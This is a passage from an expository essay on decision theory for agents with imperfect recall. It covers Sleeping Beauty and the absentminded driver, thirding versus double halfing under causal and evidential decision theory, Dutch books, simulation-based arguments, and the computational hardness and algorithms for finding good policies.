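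If there is no clock, a run may contain several points in the agent's information set. One approach assigns the run's probability to those points as a group, and dividing it equally among them gives double halfing. The other assigns the run's full probability to each point and then scales all the probabilities down, which gives thirding. Halpern and Mark Tuttle took the first approach in 1993, but left the group's probability undivided because nothing in such a problem settles how likely one time is compared with another. Halpern proves that the two approaches agree exactly when every positive-probability run that the agent considers possible passes through her information set the same number of times.

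An example that Arntzenius credits to John Collins shows how lacking a reliable clock can affect an agent with a good memory. A prisoner has two clocks, *A* and *B*, and *B* is an hour ahead of *A*. Each is equally likely to be the correct one. The guards have tossed a fair coin and will turn off his light at midnight if it landed heads. When *A* shows 11:30 p.m. and *B* shows 12:30 a.m. with the light still on, he can rule out the combination in which *B* is correct and the coin landed heads. The other three combinations are equally likely and only one of them includes heads, so his probability for heads is 1/3. Thirding and double halfing give the same answer here, because no run contains these readings twice.

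The prisoner's initial belief in heads was 1/2, and he could foresee that when the true time was 11:30, his belief would be 1/3 if *A* was correct and 1/2 if *B* was. The average is 5/12, so he expected his confidence at 11:30 to be lower than at the start. Arntzenius takes this as a reason to doubt Reflection. Halpern replies that the prisoner should trust any later belief that he can recognise when he has it, but he can't recognise his belief "at 11:30" because he won't know when it is 11:30.

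### The case for each rule

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) explains the standard argument for thirding, which is that if researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of Beauty's wakings would follow heads. A halfer can reply that heads would still come up in half of the experiments. Halpern notes that "half the trials" and "half the time" are equivalent only when there is a clock, so a frequency argument is circular. Betting arguments have a similar weakness, because what Beauty should bet depends on her decision theory as well as her beliefs.

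Halpern's most striking example against thirding uses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99. Beauty wakes once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. She begins almost certain of heads and knows she will wake whatever happens, yet if she is a thirder, she becomes 99% sure of tails when she wakes. The thirder's best reply is that a hundred such experiments would produce about 99 wakings after heads and 9,900 after tails, so if Beauty believed the coin had landed heads each time she woke, she would be wrong at nearly every waking.

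Elga argued for 1/3 without counting. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, so before she learns this she should already think "Monday and heads" as likely as "Monday and tails". Given tails, she has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so all three positions are equally likely. The step about Tuesday hardly matters, because if the two Monday positions are equally likely, heads can have probability 1/2 only if Tuesday has probability 0.

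Halpern replies that the probability of heads given that it *is* Monday can differ from the probability of heads after *learning* that it is Monday. He cites Thomason's example of a man who thinks his wife is so clever that he would never find out if she were unfaithful. Given that she is unfaithful, the man thinks it very unlikely that he will learn of it, but if he did learn that she was unfaithful, the probability that he learns of it would be 1. To apply this to Beauty, Halpern adds runs in which someone tells her the day. In these runs, double halfing gives heads probability 1/2 on Monday, as Elga wants. In the runs where nobody tells her, heads has probability 2/3 on the supposition that it is Monday. The reply shows that Elga's first step needs a further assumption, but not that the assumption is false.

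Halfers' basic argument is that Beauty's probability for heads was 1/2 on Sunday and she has learned nothing relevant since. This relies on what Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, calls doxastic conservatism, the principle that one's beliefs shouldn't change without new evidence. He notes that the drug can force Beauty to violate this principle between Monday and Tuesday. If Monday is cloudy, then on Monday evening she is confident that the sky is overcast on Monday or Tuesday. When she wakes on Tuesday with the memory gone, she is less confident, although she has learned nothing relevant. This makes it harder to insist on the principle between Sunday and Monday, though Schwarz thinks it still applies there.

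Halpern proves a formal counterpart to conservatism. If an agent has perfect recall in his sense, then under double halfing her beliefs about which run she is in always change by conditioning, and a version of Reflection holds. Thirding lacks this property, since Beauty's probability for heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday whatever she observes, and she can foresee this on Sunday.

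A small change to the story removes this advantage. Michael Titelbaum, whose work on forgetting comes up again below, imagined a friend who hangs a red sheet of paper in Beauty's room on one day and a blue sheet on the other, in an order that he chooses at random. Suppose Beauty wakes and sees red. After tails she was certain to see red on one of her two wakings, but after heads the chance was only 1/2. Every history that contains a red waking contains exactly one, so both rules give heads

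$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/2} = \frac13.$$

Blue gives the same result. A double halfer who wakes and keeps her eyes closed has credence 1/2 in heads, although she knows it will drop to 1/3 whichever colour she sees. Halpern's theorem does not apply here, because a Beauty who has forgotten the red paper by the time she sees the blue one lacks perfect recall even in his sense. A double halfer can answer that the colour she sees is evidence, since it is more likely to appear after tails than after heads. But ordinary wakings always differ in some detail, so her answer of 1/2 would then hold only for wakings that are exactly alike.

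Both rules can also assign a coin toss a probability that differs from its known chance. Titelbaum pointed this out for double halfers in 2012 with a version of the Beauty problem, and the driver's case shows it for both rules. Suppose the driver decides at each exit by tossing a coin that comes up "continue" with probability 2/3. Under double halfing, he is at the first exit and about to continue with probability 1/3, and at the second and about to continue with probability 2/9, so he gives *this* toss a probability of only 5/9 of coming up "continue". Thirding gives the correct 2/3 for this toss. But it gives the toss at the first exit a probability of 2/5 + 3/5 × 2/3 = 4/5 of coming up "continue", where double halfing gives 2/3.

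Thirding matches the known chance if the driver thinks of the toss as "this one", and double halfing matches it if he thinks of the toss by its place on the road. The thirder can explain his mismatch more easily, because he may be at the second exit, in which case the first toss has already landed on "continue". Schwarz questions whether a proposition such as "this toss lands on continue" has an objective chance. If it doesn't, the double halfer has no chance to match.

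Both rules assume that Beauty should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely given tails. According to Schwarz, some halfers reject this and hold that at each waking she should be sure which day it is, and be right. This view is less attractive for an agent whose beliefs are the same at both positions, as the driver's are at the two exits, because an agent sure of its position would be wrong at one of them.

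### Rules that do not assume an intact past self

Both formulas require a complete decision tree. A more general theory would relate any two sets of beliefs, whether the agent has learned something between them, forgotten something or both. Titelbaum proposes one in his book *Quitting Certainties* (2013). Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be everything the agent is certain of at times 1 and 2. His rule is in effect

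$$P_1(x \mid C_2) = P_2(x \mid C_1).$$

If an agent supposes at each time what she is certain of at the other, she should get the same probabilities: $P_1(x \mid C_2) = P_2(x \mid C_1)$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are what she is certain of at the two times. When she has only learned, $C_2$ includes $C_1$, so the right-hand side is $P_2(x)$ and the rule reduces to conditioning. When she has only forgotten, the left-hand side is $P_1(x)$ and the rule is conditioning in reverse. The rule has this form because her beliefs at each time come from the same underlying probabilities, conditioned on what she is certain of at that time.

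The rule explains why the woman who forgot the coin should return to 1/2. Her relevant certainties are the same as before the toss, so her probabilities should be the same. The rule also gives the Shangri-La traveller 1/2, but only if he stops being certain which path he took once he arrives. Schwarz and Arntzenius disagree about whether he should stop being certain, and the rule can't settle this because the theorist has to supply the list of certainties at each time.

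Self-locating beliefs need further treatment, since "today is Monday" can be true at one time and false at the next. Titelbaum replaces such claims with ones whose truth doesn't change over time, which is possible if the agent has a description that she is sure picks out only today. Beauty has no such description in the original problem, but the coloured paper provides one, "the day with the red paper", and the framework then gives 1/3. Applying this answer to the original problem requires assuming that the colour makes no difference, which double halfers deny.

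Titelbaum's rule still connects one person's beliefs at two times. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that no basic requirement of rationality does this. He holds that what an agent should believe at a time does not depend directly on what she believes at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Past beliefs can still matter indirectly if they have affected her present state of mind.

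One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. If one of them then gets new evidence, we can work out what she should believe without settling that question. But conditioning makes her beliefs depend on the original woman's only if the two are the same person. One could replace identity with psychological continuity, but continuity comes in degrees, and Hedden doubts that it could explain why someone's earlier beliefs should constrain a later person's. His second argument is that being rational means believing what is sensible from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

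Hedden would therefore replace conditioning with a rule about what to believe given one's present evidence, and replace Reflection with deference to anyone one considers an expert, including oneself. The LessWrong essay *person moments make sense of anthropics* makes a similar reply to Arntzenius. It treats a past self's beliefs as one more source of information, so an agent who knows that someone may have tampered with her memory should take this into account, as she would with any other source.

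The obvious objection to the time-slice theory is that it permits too much inconsistency. Hedden imagines a physicist, Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational in a way that a group of physicists who disagree does not. Hedden answers that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, while Frank's evidence stays the same, so he should keep the same beliefs. This answer works only if a body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs. If it allows several, Frank could hold a permitted view at every moment, and the theory would have no basic rule against his switching.

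Sarah Moss defends a similar view, on which an agent's present mental states determine what is rational for her at that moment, and how rational she is over her whole life depends on how rational she is at each moment. *Updating as Communication* (2012) divides a change of belief into two steps. The agent first works out what to believe from the information she recalls from her earlier self, then adjusts for what she has learned as time passed. This suits an agent whose memory is incomplete but accurate. An agent whose memory may be false also needs a way to judge how far to trust what she recalls, and Moss's comparison of updating to communication doesn't provide one. The Shangri-La traveller bases his credence of 1/2 on his knowledge of the guardians' plan rather than on his memory of the road.

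The time-slice view doesn't favor either thirding or double halfing, because neither formula uses the agent's earlier beliefs. But it weakens the argument from conservatism, which relies on Beauty's having believed in heads to degree 1/2 on Sunday. On Hedden's view, that belief matters on Monday only insofar as it affects her state of mind then. To use either formula, the agent must know which policy she has been following. A driver who had forgotten both his policy and his position would first need a belief about the policy.

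## How to choose after memory loss

A driver who still knows his policy can use either formula to estimate which exit he is at, but he also needs a decision theory. What he does at this exit is evidence about what he does at the other one, though it doesn't causally influence his choice there. Under CDT, he takes his behaviour at the other exit as given and considers changing only his present act. Under EDT, he assumes that he continues at both exits with whatever probability he picks now. Of the four pairs of formula and decision theory, only two lead him back to the plan he made in the bar, which was to continue with probability 2/3.

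### Four pairs and three answers

Suppose the driver uses thirding and CDT, and his policy is to continue with probability 2/3. He gives the first exit a probability of 3/5 and the second 2/5. If he is at the first exit and continues, he will later leave at the second with probability 1/3 and pass it with probability 2/3, which is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. His two acts are therefore worth

$$\begin{aligned}
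\text{continue:}\quad & \tfrac35\cdot 2 + \tfrac25\cdot 1 = \tfrac85,\\
\text{leave:}\quad & \tfrac35\cdot 0 + \tfrac25\cdot 4 = \tfrac85.
\end{aligned}$$

Since he is indifferent, he has no reason to depart from his policy. He would prefer to continue if his policy gave continuing a lower probability, and to leave if it gave continuing a higher one. So 2/3 is the only probability he can stick to without wanting to change his present act. Philosophers call a policy with this property *ratifiable*.

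With double halfing and CDT, the driver at the same policy gives the first exit a probability of 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he wants to depart from the plan. In general, if he continues with probability *p*, double halfing gives the first exit a probability of 1 − *p*/2, and the two acts are equally good when

$$\left(1-\tfrac p2\right)(4-3p) + \tfrac p2 \;=\; 4\cdot\tfrac p2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 3p^2 - 13p + 8 = 0.$$

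The solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.74. He continues too often because he puts more weight on the first exit, where continuing is right.

EDT with double halfing again gives 2/3. The driver is certain to see an exit, so double halfing keeps the probability he gave each complete history in the bar. Because he also treats his choice as settling what he does at both exits, he ranks his options by the same formula as before, 4*p* − 3*p*².

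Under thirding, the histories that end at home or at the motel count double, since they pass two exits. An evidential driver then maximises

$$\frac{2\,(4p-3p^2)}{1+p} = \frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p},$$

which peaks at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. In the bar, the probability that he gets past the first exit is *p*. On the road, thirding raises it to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so he is less worried about the disastrous area and more concerned to leave at the second exit.

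| Pair | Probability of continuing | Expected utility as judged in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT with double halfing | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT with thirding | about 0.53 | 1.275 |
| CDT with double halfing | about 0.74 | 1.316 |

Thirding does better than double halfing under causal decision theory but worse under evidential decision theory. A bad result is therefore evidence against the combination of a belief rule and a decision theory. One can attribute it to the belief rule only if one is already confident in the decision theory.

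*Lost memories and useless coins* concludes that all four combinations lead to "interestingly different solutions", although two of them arrive at the same probability, 2/3. The evidential driver thinks 2/3 is strictly better than any other probability. The causal driver thinks every probability is equally good at that point, and that he would lose nothing by leaving this once. His theory therefore gives him no reason to abandon the policy, but no positive reason to follow it.

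The contrast is sharper if the driver has no coin. EDT then recommends continuing, since always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0. CDT makes no stable recommendation. Suppose the driver is sure that he does the same thing at both exits, and let *c* be his probability that he continues. As Schwarz shows, he should then give probability *c*/2 to being at the second exit, *c*/2 to being at the first and continuing later, and 1 − *c* to being at the first and leaving later. Under CDT, continuing is therefore worth 4 − 3*c* and leaving is worth 2*c*, so each act looks better the less he expects to take it. The two values are equal at *c* = 4/5, where he can only remain undecided.

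The two theories are also easy to mix by accident. Schwarz says that Piccione and Rubinstein let the driver change his probability of continuing at both exits, as in EDT, but kept his probability of being at the first exit fixed at 3/5, although under EDT it should change with the policy. The resulting payoff, (8 + 6*p* − 9*p*²)/5, is highest at *p* = 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry objected that the driver's present choice does not control his choice at the other exit, and they recovered *p* = 2/3 using the causal theory.

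### A defence of continuing about half the time

One defence of 0.53 does not start from EDT. It divides the night into six possibilities, one for each of the three histories at each of two times. In one of these, the second time in the history that ends badly, the driver is already on the disastrous road. Seeing an exit rules this possibility out, so he learns something when he reaches one. If the two times in each history are equally likely to begin with, ordinary conditioning gives the histories the same probabilities as thirding, and the best probability of continuing is 0.53.

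The argument for updating in this way uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. A bookmaker offers the driver one bet in the bar and another at every exit he reaches, all on whether he ends up on the disastrous road. Suppose his odds in the bar of avoiding that road are *x* to 1. He is safe from a guaranteed loss only if his odds at an exit are 2*x* to 1, which is what conditioning gives him.

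This supports thirding, but only for a driver who evaluates bets causally. Such a driver considers only what he could win or lose on the current bet and ignores that he will accept the same bet at the other exit. But when he chooses his probability of continuing, he assumes that it applies at both exits. If he also took into account that he will accept the same bet at both exits, he would count each bet twice on the longer histories, and thirding would expose him to a guaranteed loss. The defence therefore relies on causal reasoning to justify the driver's beliefs and on evidential reasoning to recommend how often he should continue.

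It also has an awkward consequence, which its proponents accept. In the bar, the driver would give up as much as 0.058 of expected payoff (4/3 less 1.275) to bind himself to the plan, even though he knows he will regret this on the road. They conclude that neither policy is rational to commit to, and that his change of mind is consistent because he has new evidence. But he was certain in the bar that he would see an exit and so get this evidence, and his plan took that into account, so it is hard to see why the evidence should overturn the plan.

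### Why the best policy passes the causal test

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the agreement between CDT with thirding and the plan made in the bar holds in every problem of this type, not just for the driver's payoffs. One can see why in a *memoryless Cartesian environment*, a dualistic model of an agent that remembers nothing. The model specifies a set of states, the observation *m*(*s*) that the agent makes in each state *s*, the available acts, the probability of each next state given the present state and act, and a utility for each state in which the process ends. Under a policy π, the probability π(*a* | *o*) of each act *a* depends only on the present observation *o*. The expected number of steps before the process ends must be finite.

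The driver's problem has two states in which he acts and a single observation, "an exit". Newcomb's problem can also take this form. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, the copy and the agent choose in two different states with the same observation. The theorist still has to specify which part of the predictor is the copy, so the model assumes the boundary that an account of embedded agents would have to explain.

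Write *F*(*s*) for the expected number of visits to state *s* under π, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the expected utility of taking act *a* in *s* once and following π afterwards. Thirding gives each state a probability proportional to *F*(*s*). A policy therefore passes the test of CDT with thirding if, after each observation *o* that can occur, every act it might take maximises

$$\sum_{s\,:\,m(s)=o} F(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

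Now change the policy slightly. Whenever the agent observes *o*, let it take act *a* with a small extra probability ε, at the expense of another act *a*′. The ex ante expected utility changes by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{s\,:\,m(s)=o} F(s)\,\bigl[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\bigr]$$

plus terms of order ε². Each visit contributes the gain from switching acts on that visit alone, and the remaining terms cover the cases in which the agent switches on two or more visits, which become negligible as ε shrinks.

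If a policy fails the test, it sometimes takes an act *a*′ when some other act *a* has a larger sum. The expression in the formula is then positive, so a small enough shift from *a*′ to *a* raises the ex ante expected utility. Every ex ante optimal policy must therefore pass the test. For the driver, the sum is 1 × (4 − 3*p*) + *p* × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6*p*, which is the slope of 4*p* − 3*p*².

The proof also shows why CDT and thirding belong together. CDT measures the effect of a change at one visit, and thirding weights that effect by the number of visits the agent expects. Together they add up the effects of a small policy change at all visits.

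### Policies that pass and are still bad

Because the test considers only small changes, a policy can pass it without being the best. If the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for reaching the motel, his best policy is never to leave. But always leaving passes the test. A driver with that policy is certain that any exit he reaches is the first. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the next exit and get 0 instead of 1.

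Continuing with probability 1/4 does too, and it is the worst policy he could have. His ex ante expected utility is 1 − *p* + 2*p*², which has its minimum of 0.875 at *p* = 1/4. The curve is flat there, just as it would be at a peak, so the driver is indifferent between his acts. He could do better by changing his behaviour at both exits at once, but under CDT he does not believe his present choice does that.

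EDT with double halfing avoids this trap. In information set *I*, the agent compares policies *b* that differ only in what they prescribe there. A complete history *z* that passes through *I* contains *n*(*z*) possible positions, each with a share 1/*n*(*z*) of the history's probability. When the agent adds up the shares, *n*(*z*) cancels:

$$\sum_{z \text{ through } I} n(z)\,\frac{p(z\mid b)}{p(I)\,n(z)}\,u(z) \;=\; \frac{1}{p(I)}\sum_{z \text{ through } I} p(z\mid b)\,u(z).$$

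What the agent does at *I* affects neither the probability *p*(*I*) of reaching *I* nor the histories that miss *I*. So ranking policies by this sum is the same as ranking them by ex ante expected utility. Every ex ante optimal policy passes, and in a problem with only one information set, such as the driver's, no other policy does.

The cancellation also means that the agent's beliefs about its position don't affect its choice of policy. The agent divides each history's probability among the positions and then adds the pieces back together, so it could skip both steps and compare policies directly.

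With several information sets, a policy can pass even this test without being ex ante optimal. Suppose an agent chooses left or right at each of two information sets, and gets 1 for left both times, 2 for right both times and 0 otherwise. The policy "left both times" passes, because changing either choice alone leads to 0. Only an agent that compares whole policies will find that "right both times" is better. The ex ante optimal policies are thus a subset of those that pass the test of EDT with double halfing, which are a subset of those that pass the test of CDT with thirding.

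### When high payouts come from bad beliefs

Some philosophers have hoped to settle the Sleeping Beauty dispute by giving Beauty a choice and seeing which belief earns her more. James Shaw designed a game in which a thirder who follows CDT gets $200, although a different policy would earn her $250 on average. Conitzer replies with a game that has no coin, and so no dispute about belief. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time, with no memory of the other wakings. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times.

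Suppose Beauty is certain that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her payout from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right now raises her payout from nothing to $100. CDT recommends Right either way, so she ends up with $100 when she could have had $200. If she can randomise, her best policy is to press Right about 15% of the time, which gives an expected payout of $221. This policy passes the causal test, as the theorem requires, but always pressing Right also passes it.

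Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 99% Beauty plays the same game, and otherwise she gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either case, so thirders and halfers agree that she should be 99% sure she is playing the original game. If she is instead 99% sure she is playing the other game, she presses Left every time and earns more, even though her belief is wrong. A player who has to coordinate with herself can profit from a mistake, so her payout in such games is poor evidence about what she should believe.

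Conitzer therefore restricts the comparison to *additive games*. In an additive game, Beauty's action at one waking does not change the number of later wakings or what she knows at them, and its effect on her total payout does not depend on her actions at other wakings, so she does not need to coordinate her actions across wakings. Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT maximises her ex ante expected payout in every additive game, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not.

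In his example, Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Pressing Left pays *L* at a heads waking, and pressing Right pays 2 at each tails waking. Before the experiment, the expected value is *L*/2 for always pressing Left and ½ × 2 × 2 = 2 for always pressing Right. Beauty should therefore press Right if *L* is 3 and Left if *L* is 5. On waking, her options have the following values under each of the four pairs.

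| Pair | Left, *L* = 3 | Left, *L* = 5 | Right | Choice when *L* = 3 | Choice when *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 1 | 5/3 | 4/3 | Right | Left |
| EDT with double halfing | 3/2 | 5/2 | 2 | Right | Left |
| CDT with double halfing | 3/2 | 5/2 | 1 | Left (wrong) | Left |
| EDT with thirding | 1 | 5/3 | 8/3 | Right | Right (wrong) |

An agent in the Sleeping Beauty problem should count the second tails waking exactly once. A thirder counts it in her beliefs by giving more weight to tails, while an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) counts it in the consequences, because she expects to act the same way at both wakings. An agent who combines EDT with thirding therefore counts it twice, and one who combines causal decision theory (CDT) with double halfing doesn't count it at all.

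### Dutch books against forgetful agents

The same mistake in counting makes an agent vulnerable to Dutch books. Suppose Beauty is a halfer who follows CDT. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays $15 if the coin lands tails and costs $15 if it lands heads. Each time she wakes, he offers another that pays $10 for heads and costs $10 for tails. She regards both bets as fair, and a tiny bonus would make her accept them. After heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and after tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way.

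An evidential halfer would refuse the second bet because she expects to lose it twice if the coin landed tails. A thirder who follows CDT would refuse it because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. Conitzer's theorem extends this protection to all sets of bets that form an additive game. Beauty must know and remember which bets the bookmaker will offer, her bets must not affect later wakings or other bets, and the offers must be the same at wakings she can't tell apart. If the offers differed, they would give her information about which waking it was.

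Evidential halfers have a different weakness, which appears when two information sets are mirror images. Conitzer considers a three-sided coin that lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. After heads, Beauty wakes once in a red room, say, and after tails she wakes once in a blue room. If the coin lands on its edge, she wakes once in each room. At each waking she presses Left or Right. Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and Right pays 2 at each waking after edge. Always pressing Left has an expected payoff of 2, and always pressing Right has an expected payoff of 4/3.

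When she wakes in the red room, she gives heads and edge a probability of 1/2 each. Thirding gives the same probabilities because no history contains two red wakings. But she faces the same problem in both rooms, so pressing Right here is strong evidence that she also presses Right in the blue room. She therefore values Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2 and Left at 3/2, and chooses Right, which is the worse policy.

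One more bet turns this into a guaranteed loss. Before the toss, the bookmaker offers Beauty $2.50 unless the coin lands on its edge, in which case she pays $4.50. This is worth about 17 cents to her on average. At each waking he offers a bet that costs her $3 after heads or tails and pays her $2 after edge. Reasoning as before, she values this at ½ × (−3) + ½ × 4 = 50 cents and accepts. After heads or tails she wins $2.50 and loses $3, and after edge she loses $4.50 and wins $4, so she always loses 50 cents overall. Conitzer gives a similar but more elaborate Dutch book.

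This does not contradict the theorem about EDT and double halfing, because the agent in that theorem assumed that changing its behaviour in one information set would not change its behaviour in the others. An evidential agent needs a reason for that assumption when another information set is an exact mirror image of its own. One proposed repair is for Beauty to identify with every chooser whose acts perfectly match hers, whichever room it is in. She then gives heads, tails and edge a probability of 1/3 each, values Left at 2 and Right at 4/3, and chooses correctly. But to do this she must ignore evidence she has, the colour of her room, and EDT with self-locating beliefs then becomes a roundabout way of choosing a policy in advance.

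### Changing beliefs to rescue causal decision theory

The theorem about CDT with thirding covers exact copies of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine whether it extends to parts of the world that merely resemble or predict the agent. They start with Newcomb's problem. CDT normally recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice has no effect on what is already in them. But if the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the predictor's simulation, its choice may cause the predictor to fill the closed box. Taking only that box is then better by

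$$0.5\times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5\times \$1{,}000 = \$499{,}500.$$

To generalise this, Cooper and colleagues describe each such part of the world by a *dependence function*, which gives its policy as a function of the agent's. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

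$$\tfrac16 + 2p^2 - \tfrac43 p^3.$$

This is how Theodora would behave if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then took the majority's act with probability 5/6 and the other act with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were seven of her, six of them simulations. With thirding, CDT then permits three policies: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. The last is ex ante optimal. The second is the worst policy available, so this method has the same weakness as the original theorem.

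Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependence function comes from a fixed number of simulations exactly when it is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If the function is only continuous, increasingly large sets of simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and the best policies of the approximate problems converge to best policies of the original problem.

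If the function is differentiable, the agent doesn't need simulations. It gives every other part of the world a probability proportional to the expected number of times that part acts, multiplied by how strongly the part's policy responds to small changes in the agent's own. Cooper and colleagues call this *generalised generalised thirding*. In a second version of the example, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora's probability of cooperating involves a square root, so no finite number of simulations reproduces it. Dorothea has a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's two decisions has a weight of 2, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 0.8/4.8 = 1/6 to being herself. She expects to gain 1/2 and lose 1/3 by cooperating, so she cooperates, which is the ex ante optimal policy.

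The method has limits that a better rule for forming beliefs cannot remove. If dependence functions can be discontinuous, there is a problem whose only ex ante optimal policy fails the causal test under every reasonable set of self-locating beliefs. Beliefs are reasonable here if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, regards its act as making that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no probability to states that cannot occur. The results also require the other parts of the world to randomise independently each time they act.

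Even where the method works, it is unclear whether it describes what an agent should believe. Infinitely many sets of weights lead to the same accepted policies, so the second example doesn't establish 1/6 as the correct probability. An agent also has little reason to think it might be a simulation if it knows that the predictor has only read a questionnaire. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, but this makes self-location depend on behaviour rather than on evidence about where the agent is. Their standard is also evidential, because they call a policy optimal if it is best when the agent's policy counts as evidence about everyone else's. They show that an agent using CDT can often match this standard by including the correlation between policies in its beliefs about who it is.

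### How hard it is to find a good policy

Every best policy passes these tests, but one reason to settle for a policy that passes without being best is that a best policy can be hard to compute. With perfect recall, a computer can find a lone agent's best policy in *polynomial time*, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall, expected utility can be almost any polynomial, and in 2023 Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected utility is *NP-hard*, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

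The problem can be NP-hard with or without absentmindedness. It is NP-hard for an absentminded agent with a single information set in a tree only three moves deep, and for an agent that is never absentminded in a tree four moves deep with two acts at each information set.

Tewolde and colleagues also showed that the policies that pass the test of CDT with thirding are the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points* of the expected-utility function. At such a point, no small permitted change to the policy brings a gain proportional to the size of the change. The peaks of the driver's curve are points of this kind, and so are some of its troughs. They also showed that if a policy passes the test of EDT with double halfing, the agent cannot improve it by changing what it does in any one information set. In 2024, Tewolde and colleagues compared how hard it is to find each kind of policy. In the table, the error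 is how far the policy may fall short of the exact condition.

| Permitted error | Deciding whether a policy reaches a target | Finding one that passes EDT with double halfing | Finding one that passes CDT with thirding |
|---|---|---|---|
| shrinks exponentially as the tree grows | NP-complete | PLS-complete | CLS-complete |
| shrinks polynomially as the tree grows | NP-complete | polynomial time | polynomial time |

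A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. PLS contains problems that a computer can solve by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring solution until none is left. CLS contains similar problems about continuous functions. Problems in both classes always have a solution, though finding one may take very long. Researchers believe that CLS is strictly easier than PLS and that neither is easy in general.

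So if a moderate error is acceptable, an agent can quickly find a policy that its later selves will accept, while even an approximately best policy may be too hard to compute. The results for EDT require a fixed limit on the number of acts at each information set. Without that limit, finding a policy that passes the evidential test is no easier than finding a best policy, because only the best policies pass when a problem has a single information set. Finding the best of the acceptable policies, rather than just any acceptable one, is again NP-hard.

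### What algorithms find in practice

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much these differences matter on 61 problems of three kinds. In some, a tester runs an AI agent in simulation one or more times before deploying it, and the agent can't tell the tests from reality. In others, the agent searches a network of people for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone it finds unsuitable. This resembles a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss. The rest are random trees.

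They compared Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best policy and stops once it has proved that no other policy is better, with methods that look only for a policy that passes the causal test. The simplest of these methods is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the policy a small step in the direction that improves it fastest. The gradient has one component for each act in each information set, equal to the sum over visits from the proof above. One pass down the tree gives the probability of reaching each decision point, and one pass back up gives the utility of each act there.

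*Regret matching* comes from game theory, where researchers had used it mainly to solve large two-player zero-sum games. For every act, the program keeps a running total of how much better that act would have done than the policy it was using. It then chooses each act with probability proportional to its total, ignoring acts with negative totals. Unlike gradient descent, regret matching doesn't need a step size.

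| Method | Finished (% of problems) | Found the highest value of any method (% of problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1 | 44.3 |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4 | 60.7 |
| Regret matching | 83.6 | 70.5 |
| Regret matching, with negative totals reset to zero | 90.2 | 70.5 |

Most runs had a four-hour limit. Gurobi finished only on small problems. The version of regret matching that resets negative totals had the best average rank for convergence speed. AMSGrad finished most often, but Tewolde and colleagues gave it the best of 27 settings for each problem, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune. In one simulation problem with about 540,000 decision points and outcomes, Gurobi had reached a value of 6.41 at the time limit. Every local method reached 8.54, and regret matching did so in under 20 seconds.

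These scores suggest that bad policies that pass the causal test are less of a danger in practice than in theory. Among the problems for which Tewolde and colleagues list individual results, the local methods found a best policy in every one that Gurobi finished. But those problems were small, and several came from the structured families rather than the random one. On a random tree of about 35,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00 but ran out of time before proving it was the best, while the local methods stopped between 0.92 and 0.95. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both settle on a policy that passes the test and is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

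## Identifying agents in physical and causal descriptions

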